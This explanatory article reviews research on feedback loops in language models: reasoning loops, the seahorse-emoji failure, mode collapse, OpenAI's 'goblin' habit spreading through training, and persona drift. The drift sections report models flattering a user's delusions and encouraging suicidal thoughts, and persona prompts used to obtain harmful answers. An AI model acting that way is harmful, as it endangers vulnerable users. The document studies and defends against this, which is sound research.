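With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the writer makes progress 70% of the time. The student assigns 0.3 to the easy step and splits the remaining 0.7 among five hard steps, leaving 0.14 for each. Greedy decoding therefore always takes the easy step when it uses the student's probabilities, although it would always make progress with the writer's. Three hard steps would be enough to cause this, because 0.7/3 is less than 0.3. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the student takes it again and loops.

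The proposition covers an extreme case in which the student can't distinguish the situations at all. To see whether a real transformer behaves similarly, Pipis and colleagues trained one with about 85 million parameters on an artificial path-finding task. Each prompt listed the connections in a star-shaped graph, where a start node leads to a central root with five outward paths, one of which ends at the goal. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had shown in 2024 that transformers learn to follow such a path once they are on it but have trouble choosing the right one at the root.

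The training texts were walks that, at every node, moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise returned to the start. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often alternated between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the model learned more easily which one to choose at the root, and it hardly looped. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because a padding error affected the first experiments.

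Pipis and colleagues found a second kind of loop that doesn't require a hard step. In another version of the task, the training walks picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model made small errors that persisted, so a path that was slightly more probable than the others on one visit to the start was usually still the most probable on the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the model tended to repeat the same path. On average, it went down its most visited path 11.84 times, and it reached the goal in 44.43% of cases.

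OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It misapplied the rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Unlike the model that kept restating how to form a word, it progressed through the problem on each attempt, but it repeated the same faulty reasoning.

### Why temperature does not repair the error

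Raising the temperature helps a model leave these loops sooner, but usually for a wrong step. In the example with one easy step and five hard ones, the chance of the easy step is 90% at a temperature of 0.2, 30% at 1 and about 23% at 2. The chance of the correct hard step rises from 2% to 14% and then to 15%. It never exceeds one in six, because all six steps become equally likely at extremely high temperatures. The writer took the correct step 70% of the time.

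The trained transformer showed the same limit. Pipis and colleagues trained it on walks that sometimes explored the wrong paths, so that it could learn to try another path after a failure. At temperature 1, it reached the goal in 72.25% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students, which are open reasoning models, mostly stop looping at higher temperatures but still write much longer chains than their teacher.

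When the errors are small, sampling at a positive temperature is enough for high accuracy. In the version of the task where all five paths are equally good choices, it raised accuracy to about 99%. At temperature 1, the model's walks were almost as long as those in the training data (29.56 steps against 29.92). A low looping rate by itself therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to reason well or just escapes loops by chance, so the length of its successful chains is a useful second measure.

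High temperatures don't stop every loop. *Circular Reasoning* found that numerical loops persisted at a temperature of 1. Even if the sampler picks a different digit, the model may resume the pattern afterwards.

### The seahorse emoji

Asking a chatbot for the seahorse emoji can produce a loop because no such emoji exists. Many models answer that it does, output a different one, label it wrong and try again. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from Theia Vogel, who analysed the failure in 2025. Many people believe the emoji exists, so the claim may be in the training data, or models may infer it from the many other sea animals that have emojis. The body that approves emojis rejected a proposal for a seahorse in 2018.

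Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, reports that Vogel examined the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they already favour. In the late layers, Vogel found a representation that combined "seahorse" and "emoji". For a real emoji, a combination like this leads to the right output. Brian Huang, quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, explains that no token stands for a seahorse emoji, so the model outputs the closest match, perhaps a fish.

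Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can recognise it as a fish or a dolphin and write a correction. The correction depends on the text channel, because it responds to a token that differs from what the earlier activations represented. But the question is still in the prompt and the false belief is still in the weights, so the next attempt builds the same representation and fails in the same way.

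seahorse-bench, a website that collects models' answers to the question, shows this inside a chain of thought. The open model gpt-oss-20b proposed the dolphin emoji, wrote that this was a dolphin, and proposed it again, with "Wait", "Actually" and "Let's recall" between the attempts. Google's Gemma 4 can also get stuck in endless self-correction. By contrast, Spicker describes sequences in which each wrong emoji pushes the model towards a different one. In those cases the written text works against exact repetition, even though the model keeps failing at the same task.

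An experimenter could test how much the written attempts contribute to the loop by letting the model fail five times, deleting those attempts from the text, and sampling again. If the false belief alone sustains the loop, the next attempt should fail about as often as before. If the earlier dolphin emojis make another one more likely, deleting them should change which emoji the model picks.

Correcting the model's belief that a seahorse emoji exists should end the loop. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT kept changing its answer, while Gemini and Meta AI answered that there was no such emoji. Both Gemini and Meta AI also mentioned the blog post about the phenomenon, so they may have learned the answer from writing about other models' failures.

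### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict loops on hard problems and report that a model grows more confident as it repeats the same text. A loop that starts from an error in learning can also depend on the written text. In the star graph, the error makes a particular choice likely at the root. When the model writes the start node, the text leads it back to the root, where it makes the same choice again.

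The two explanations differ on whether earlier cycles make the next one more likely from the beginning. If the text already written keeps the model in the loop, a model that has retried a step eight times should be more likely to retry it again than one that has retried it twice. If the cause is an error in learning, the probability should stay about the same until something else raises it.

In the path-finding task, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant however often the model had already returned there, but the model still looped. Pipis and colleagues then replaced one training text in a thousand with a walk that only alternated between the start and the root. After this training, the probability rose towards 1 as a loop continued. A model can therefore loop under greedy decoding without self-reinforcement, but a very small amount of repetitive training data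 can produce self-reinforcement.

The model's persistent preferences also make copying less likely as the main cause. When Pipis and colleagues compared consecutive visits to the root, the model's first choice was the same 80.46% of the time. Copying could explain this, because the model's earlier choices are in the text. But its second choice was also the same 60.29% of the time, although greedy decoding never follows the second choice. The simplest explanation is that the model's ranking of the paths comes mostly from its weights and the prompt. Earlier visits could still help keep the whole ranking stable, so the result doesn't rule out copying.

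The earlier attempts in a model's context can also prevent a loop if training teaches the model to use them that way. When the training walks were slightly less likely to repeat a path, the model never took the same path twice under greedy decoding, and its accuracy rose to 100%.

The most direct evidence from real models comes from the problem about pairs of letters. Pipis and colleagues took the student's text just before the final loop and had the teacher continue it, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress and did not loop, although the student had looped after the same text, as the learning-error account predicts. But this is a single chain, and the text stopped before the verbatim repetition began, so the teacher did not have to escape from twenty identical sentences. The teacher was also continuing text it might not have written itself, and Macar and colleagues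 found in a different setting that models often override such text.

Numerical loops are easier to explain through the written text. They are about as common in pretrained models as in reasoning models. They can begin with correct digits, so the model's first error may be failing to leave the pattern.

Neither study measured how the chance of another retry in a statement loop depends on the number of earlier attempts, while the model is still repeating itself in different words. An experimenter could take a chain with eight failed attempts, make versions that keep only one, two or four of them, and sample many continuations of each from a clean cache. Replacing the removed sentences with resampled ones would keep the versions equally long, so that text length doesn't affect the result. A retry rate that rises with the number of attempts would support *Circular Reasoning*, and a flat one would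 support Pipis and colleagues. Recording SAE features in the same continuations would also show whether particular features return with each attempt, which neither study examined.

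## Loss of variety in outputs

Mode collapse is the tendency of many independent rollouts to be similar. It is visible only when someone samples the same prompt repeatedly, because each text can be fluent and free of repetition. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye,". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

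Loss of variety has three possible causes. Training may have left the model with a narrow output distribution, so that it favours one answer from the first token. A feedback loop within each rollout may amplify a small early bias as the model processes its own text. Or the loop may run across training rounds, with one model's outputs becoming training data for the next.

Early observations suggested that training caused the loss of variety. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus described mode collapse, or loss of variety, in tuned models. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answers people prefer, made summaries less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) recounts that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference for instruction following.

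### The first token as a test

Suppose 90 of 100 answers to "Name a colour" begin with "Blue". A token loop cannot be the cause, because the model had no generated text in its input when it produced that word. For a reasoning model, this argument applies to the first token of the chain of thought, since the visible answer comes after a lot of generated text.

Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same:

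C = Σ p²

If 90 of a model's 100 answers are the same colour and the other ten are ten different colours, the collision probability C is 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811. Its inverse, 1.2, is the number of equally likely colours that would give the same result. If people's answers had a collision probability of 0.28, the model's would be 2.9 times as high. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more varied than people's.

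Real models behave much like the invented example. According to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it names cities. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

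Longer answers often start with just as little variety. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examines the first word of solutions to school mathematics problems, usually something like "First" or "To". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most likely first word had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most likely about 0.001%. Forcing the model to start with the twentieth reduced its accuracy only from 87.7% to 85.4%. It also made the solutions more varied, even when Kim and No excluded the first word from the comparison. Low variety in the first word can therefore reduce variety in the whole text. This influence passes through the text channel, but only forwards, so it isn't a loop.

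How narrow the outputs are may also depend on the context. *Moir* (2026) describes an experiment in which OLMo-2-7B-Instruct generated text from only a start marker. More than 52% of the texts began with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When the experimenters put one random token before the generated text, the most common first token appeared in only 0.66% of texts.

### Variety at each position in the text

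For longer answers, an analyst can plot variety against position, for example by sampling 100 rollouts, cutting each into windows of 20 tokens, and grouping the windows at each position by content. The inverse of the collision probability is the effective number of different contents at that position. If this number is close to 1 from the start, training or the prompt has already narrowed the distribution. If it falls from 15 to 2, the rollouts start differently and then converge. A loop through the text could cause this, but so could the prompt, for instance by asking for a moral at the end.

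It helps to plot a second curve for how predictable each text is. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

The branching factor B is the effective number of choices per token, calculated from the total entropy of the model's output, H, and its length in tokens, N. B can fall while the rollouts stay different from each other. For example, once one of 100 stories is set on a submarine, its next word becomes easier to predict, but the other 99 stories may be set elsewhere.

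Self-reinforcement can even keep rollouts different from one another. Suppose half the stories start at sea and half in a city, and each setting tends to sustain itself. If both are equally persistent, the split stays at 50%. Now suppose each new sentence moves a city story to the sea with probability 0.05 and a sea story to the city with probability 0.01. The share of sea stories rises from 50% to 74% after 20 sentences and approaches 83%. A loop inside rollouts therefore causes mode collapse only if most rollouts end up in the same loop.

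Yang and colleagues found that tuned models had roughly two to five times fewer choices per token than base models, which have had only pretraining. At the start of an answer the difference could be tenfold, for example 1.2 choices instead of 12. The number of choices, called the branching factor, also usually fell as the text went on in both kinds of model, even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

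To find out why the branching factor fell, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote. They conclude that a model's choices narrow because its own output becomes part of its input. But the random tokens differ from the model's text both because the model didn't write them and because they make no sense, and any coherent text makes the next word easier to predict. A fairer comparison would use human-written openings of the same length. Only a lower branching factor after the model's own text than after the human text would suggest that the model's own output has a special effect.

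Variety can also shrink as a text gets longer, even without feedback. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that a model's ranking of tokens mixes valid and invalid ones, so a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens also discards some valid ones. If each step keeps 90% of the valid continuations, only 12% of the valid texts are still reachable after 20 steps. The proportion lost at each step is constant here, but it would grow in a self-strengthening loop.

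### What training does to the distribution

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, in which both answers had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more likely more helpful. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward for an answer y as:

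r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. RLHF maximises this reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

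Suppose three colours are equally good answers and the base model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.1 for β, γ is 6, and the probabilities become 74%, 13% and 13%. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, and it applies before the model has written anything.

Much of the loss of variety happens before preference training, so a preference for typical text can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model's poems were at different stages of training. The score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and then to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

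The examples used in fine-tuning seem to strongly affect how much variety a model loses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. Fine-tuning on reasoning text from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety. A version fine-tuned on broader examples lost 38% at this stage, but direct preference optimization (DPO) removed another 23 points. Both versions finished with just over a third of the base model's variety. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93%.

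Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that 38% of the drop in variety on one set of programming tasks remained when they considered only correct answers.

When the reasoning models were made to answer without a chain of thought, their accuracy often fell sharply, but variety generally didn't recover. Reading back a chain of thought therefore can't be the main reason their answers are alike. In story writing, variety did rise slightly, by 0.046 on a scale where the base model scored 0.54 and the reasoning model about 0.20. This is consistent with the written reasoning steering stories towards similar plots.

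Mode collapse is not inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues compared four tuned models with human survey answers and human solutions to programming problems, using a collision ratio that is above 1 when a model's outputs are less varied than people's. On the surveys, three models had ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

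### Different models with the same answer

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

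These models never read one another's answers during the experiment, so feedback loops within each model could explain the agreement only if all the models had the same attractors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or training on text from other models, may explain it, but they could not check this for closed models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity figures exaggerate the effect. The original study compared its figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is typically only 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. The current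 version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper says that unrelated prompts are only a reference for the scale.

The two groups also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In answers from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90.2%. The second most common comparison, a thief, appeared in 4.5%, and weaving was one of many rarer ones, at 3.3%. The answers are still very concentrated, but the river is an ancient human metaphor and neither study has a usable sample of people's answers, so it is unclear whether the models are narrower than people. The metaphor in a sentence such as "Time is a river" also appears within a few tokens, which leaves little room for feedback.

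### When reading back adds variety

Feedback through the text can counteract a loss of variety, because a model that sees its earlier answers may choose a different one. *B-score* (2025) measures this effect by asking a question in 30 separate conversations and then repeatedly in one conversation. An answer's score is its frequency in the separate conversations minus its frequency in the single one. A high score means that the model favours the answer when it starts afresh but corrects this bias when it can see its earlier answers. For example, if a model answered "Blue" 90% of the time in the separate conversations and 20% of the time in the single one, the score for "Blue" would be 0.7.

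The same effect may explain much of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method of prompting a model for several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. They argue that asking for probabilities is important because it brings out the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities added little to asking for many answers. With either request in the system prompt and up to 50 answers, GPT-4o's coverage score was 68.1% for the simple request for many answers and 68.6% for Verbalized Sampling. Human ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues are partly consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 4, the variety of jokes rose from 1.83 for single requests to 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities.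 For stories, the plain list hardly helped, but adding probabilities raised the score from 2.76 to 3.06.

### Paraphrases that return every second round

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model's complete output becomes its next input. They had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. In each round the model wrote ten candidates, and the most likely one went on to the next round.

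The texts usually settled into a cycle that repeated every two rounds. In one example, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster as "a safeguard to prevent" something in round 7, changed this to "a protection to stop" in round 8, and changed it back in round 9. The experimenters measured this pattern by calculating the edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds before, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the average from 1. A perfect cycle would score 1. The scores included 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

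The experimenters tried to break the cycle, but it continued when they switched randomly between four prompts or alternated between four models. Higher temperatures made the paraphrases differ more, but the cycle remained until the text became nonsense. Swapping words in 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62, while substituting synonyms lowered it only to 0.73.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to self-reinforcement, since the models became more confident in their paraphrases from round to round. A simpler explanation is a fixed preference combined with an instruction to change the wording. If a model ranks wording A first and wording B second, it will rephrase A as B and B as A, even if neither preference gets stronger. When the experimenters also showed the model the previous paraphrase and asked for something different from both, the period became three,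 as this explanation predicts. Choosing the most likely candidate in each round also helps the cycle, and choosing one at random weakened it.

The loop runs through written text, because the model receives nothing else from the previous round. But it depends on someone feeding the text back with the same kind of request, so it cannot explain why 100 independent answers to one prompt are alike. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) also found convergence in conversations between models, which feed text back in this way.

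### Goblins and loops across training rounds

A loop during generation ends with the conversation, but a loop across training rounds changes the model's weights and so affects every new conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest public example, a verbal habit in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger by GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality.

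The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. Its instructions to use playful language explain part of the difference. OpenAI also found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward used to train the personality tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem.

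The habit spread beyond the personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears in more of the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes more likely to write the word.

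A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and showed that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes a stopgap instruction that bans mentions of such creatures in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

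The evidence for the first three steps is good, because OpenAI compared rewards directly and tracked mentions during training. For the last two, OpenAI reports that the fine-tuning data contained the words, but not how much those examples contributed. Training one copy of a model with the examples and another without them would measure this. The goblin mentions are also a habit of vocabulary, and answers that share the word can differ in everything else.

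Training on model outputs can reduce variety even when no reward favours a particular word. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training on generated data removes rare cases. For example, an answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 sampled training examples. If it is absent, a model that copied those examples exactly would never give the answer again.

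Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own outputs. Kim and No found that the probability of the most common opener rose steadily during training with GRPO. They point out that this opener appears in most of the successful rollouts, so training reinforces it along with the rest of the output. This doesn't fully explain the rise, because the opener is also in most of the failed rollouts, where training penalizes it.

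### How much a loop through the text can explain

A loop through the text explains none of the loss of variety in one-word answers, such as colours and weekdays. It also can't explain why a tuned model starts an answer with about 1.2 choices per token, compared with 12 for its base model. Base models also narrow their choices as they write, so this narrowing alone doesn't account for the difference between base and tuned models.

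Feedback could still reduce variety in long answers. Even 1.2 choices per token allow about 80 million different texts of 100 tokens, and a shared attractor could lead them to a few endings. It is unknown whether this happens often, because none of these studies tested whether features reactivated themselves through the generated text.

An experimenter could measure how much the loop reduces variety by using a prompt that produces stories with varied openings and similar endings. Suppose 30 of 100 stories mention a lighthouse in the first 100 tokens and 80 mention one at the end. The experimenter samples 100 new stories with the lighthouse feature ablated for the first 100 tokens, then recomputes the cache without the ablation and lets the model continue normally. If 60 of the new stories end at a lighthouse, the feature's early effect on the text accounts for 20 of the original 80. The other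 60 are due to the prompt, the model's learned preferences or feedback that starts later.

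## Persona shifts in long conversations

A chatbot that begins a conversation as a helpful assistant can end it as a mystic or a devoted companion. A feedback loop could produce this change gradually. Suppose a user asks a model about its inner life, and a feature for mystical speech becomes weakly active. The model writes that something stirs beneath its words. On the next turn, the input includes that sentence as part of the model's own earlier message. People who write mystically usually continue to do so, so the sentence is evidence that the speaker will too. The feature becomes more active, and the next reply is more mystical.

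A feature for a mystical persona would excite itself over whole replies, instead of single tokens, if it made the model write mystical text that activated the feature again in later turns. But the persona might also persist because the user asks for mysticism in every message, or because the subject calls for it regardless of what the model wrote before. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst needs a way to measure the persona at each turn.

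### A direction for the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built such a measure for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, to tell each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. Each character had five prompts, and under each prompt the model answered 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is speaking, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per character. A second model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the in-character answers. This gave them a vector for each character, and sometimes two, because they averaged full and partial performances separately.

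The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction was much the same in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters at the other. The models' ordinary answers, written without a character to play, were almost at the reviewers' end of this direction but nearer the middle of the other leading directions.

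The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction:

v = average activation in ordinary answers − average of the vectors for fully played characters

The projection of an activation onto v measures how close the model is to its usual persona. Steering confirmed that the axis affects what the model writes. When researchers prompted Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, but after they steered it away from its assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

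Part of this contrast exists before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose less often. When a model leaves the assistant persona, associations from pretraining may therefore move it towards spiritual language.

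The axis measures distance from the assistant persona but doesn't identify the persona that replaces it. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are more specific. Each is a direction for a single trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and is extracted using a description of that trait. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers can use these vectors to detect changes in a model's character after fine-tuning, and steering during training may prevent those changes. An analyst could look for a loop within one conversation by tracking the sycophancy vector from reply to reply.

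### Where the persona drifts

Lu and colleagues followed the axis through simulated conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they invented five users and generated 20 topics per user, for 100 conversations per domain. Another model played the user for up to 15 turns. To check that the results didn't depend on which model played the user, they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in that role.

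The models drifted slightly in conversations about code and writing but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, with all three simulated users.

Declining attention to the system prompt, a known cause of persona drift, can't explain this result. In earlier experiments, Li and colleagues gave models a persona in the system prompt and found that they departed from it within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declined. The models that Lu and colleagues tested had no system prompt, and their assistant persona came from training.

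Each point on the curves is an average over the conversations that lasted at least that long. As with run lengths in repetition loops, the average can fall even when no single conversation has drifted, if those closest to the assistant persona finished early. Individual conversations that the researchers examined did drift, so this effect can't fully explain the decline, but it could exaggerate the slope.

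To find out what shifts a model's persona, Lu and colleagues grouped user messages by meaning. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or a clearer edit kept the reply near the assistant end. Four kinds of message led to replies far from it: demands that the model reflect on its own processes, demands that it describe its experience (such as what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out"), requests to write in a particular voice, and emotional disclosures.

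### Harmful answers and activation capping

Drift can make a model easier to misuse. Lu and colleagues tested Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 2,750 different openings, each combining a role prompt with a harmless question. They recorded where each answer fell on the axis, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions in separate conversations. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful second answers were very rare when the first was near the assistant end.

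The role prompt could have caused both the first answer's distance from the assistant persona and the harm in the second answer. A model told to be a demon will write a first answer far from that persona and may then give a harmful second one, even if the first answer has no effect on the second. The correlation is therefore useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that drift in earlier text makes later text harmful.

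Activation capping provides causal evidence about the axis itself. It changes the activation vector h only when the projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and v has length 1. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. Ordinary steering would change the activation in both cases.

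Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. Capping a single layer did little. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle or later part of the network. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to obtain harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so results on new tests would probably be slightly worse. Without steering, the harmful prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so many still worked with capping.

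The method also visibly changed drifting conversations. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a theory of AI consciousness, and the model's position fell as the user rejected its cautious replies. When the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen answered that the user was not losing touch with reality and later called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, a user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama, which eventually encouraged their suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues replayed both conversations with the same user messages and capping on. Qwen discussed consciousness with more reserve, and Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

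Capping shows that the model's position on the axis affects its behaviour, but does not show what moved the model there. The experiments that held a feature active throughout a text have the same limitation.

### The latest message or the model's own replies

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position. For each model, they converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings and fitted a regression. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, and much less on its previous position.

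This result counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which the model's own replies sustain the persona and the user ignores them. If that were happening, the latest message should predict the next reply poorly. The result also counts against a process in which every message pushes the model one step further, because the message would then predict the change from one reply to the next.

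Users respond to what a model writes. If a model calls itself a uniquely understanding companion, a lonely user may confide more, which draws a more intimate reply. The feedback loop then runs through the user, and the user's latest message contains much of the information about the model's previous position. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation so far.

The same figures can come from opposite causes, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, the model's earlier position has no effect on its later one. In the second, the earlier position does affect the later one, and the user's message has no effect.

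| | What determines the next position | What the user's messages do | Position explained by latest message | Change explained by latest message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | The latest message, plus chance | Resemble the previous message, with a correlation of 0.5 | 60% | 11% |
| Loop through the model's replies | 0.8 times the previous position, plus chance | Echo the tone of the model's last reply | 64% | 10% |

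In both cases, most of the change from one reply to the next is random, so nothing predicts it well. The regression doesn't distinguish between the model following the user and the user following the model.

The high figure for position may also reflect differences between conversation topics. A message about a software bug usually comes from a conversation about code, where models stay close to the assistant persona anyway. Repeating the regression on therapy-like conversations alone, with the model's previous position as a second predictor, would remove this effect.

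One of the case studies gives more direct evidence that a persona need not sustain itself. The first message told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's position dropped, and it gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background lowered the position further, but requests for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, raised it. After enough of these requests, Qwen was back in the assistant's range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the rollouts. The broker's earlier replies were still in the text, but they were not enough to maintain the persona once the user asked for something else.

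That is a single conversation, and the user was pulling the model back. A fairer test would keep the user's messages fixed and change only the model's earlier replies. An experimenter could take twelve user messages from a conversation that drifted and pair them with the original replies in one version and with replies from a capped replay in another. For each version, the experimenter would then switch capping off, recompute the cache from the text and have the model write the thirteenth reply. If the model's position is the same in both versions, the user's messages are enough to explain it. If it is further from the assistant persona after the original replies, the model's own words contributed. A third version, in which the simulated user answers freely, would show how much the user adds to the loop. The test applies the logic of steering for a few tokens and then stopping to whole replies.

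### Spirals of distress

Apologies and self-criticism are another possible loop, since a model that has called itself useless may keep criticizing itself. Anthropic measured something close to this for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It looked at expressions of emotion in text, without assuming that the model felt anything. In a sample of real conversations with earlier Claude models, 1.7% contained negative expressions, and 97% of these involved both a failed task and criticism from the user.

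Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 play various difficult users, with 30 conversations for each type of user. Two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, first apologised for a mistake in the usual way, but expressed more and more intense distress as the user kept criticising them. Mythos Preview and other later models generally did not escalate in this way. The two older models also sometimes copied the emotions of a distressed user, which the later models avoided.

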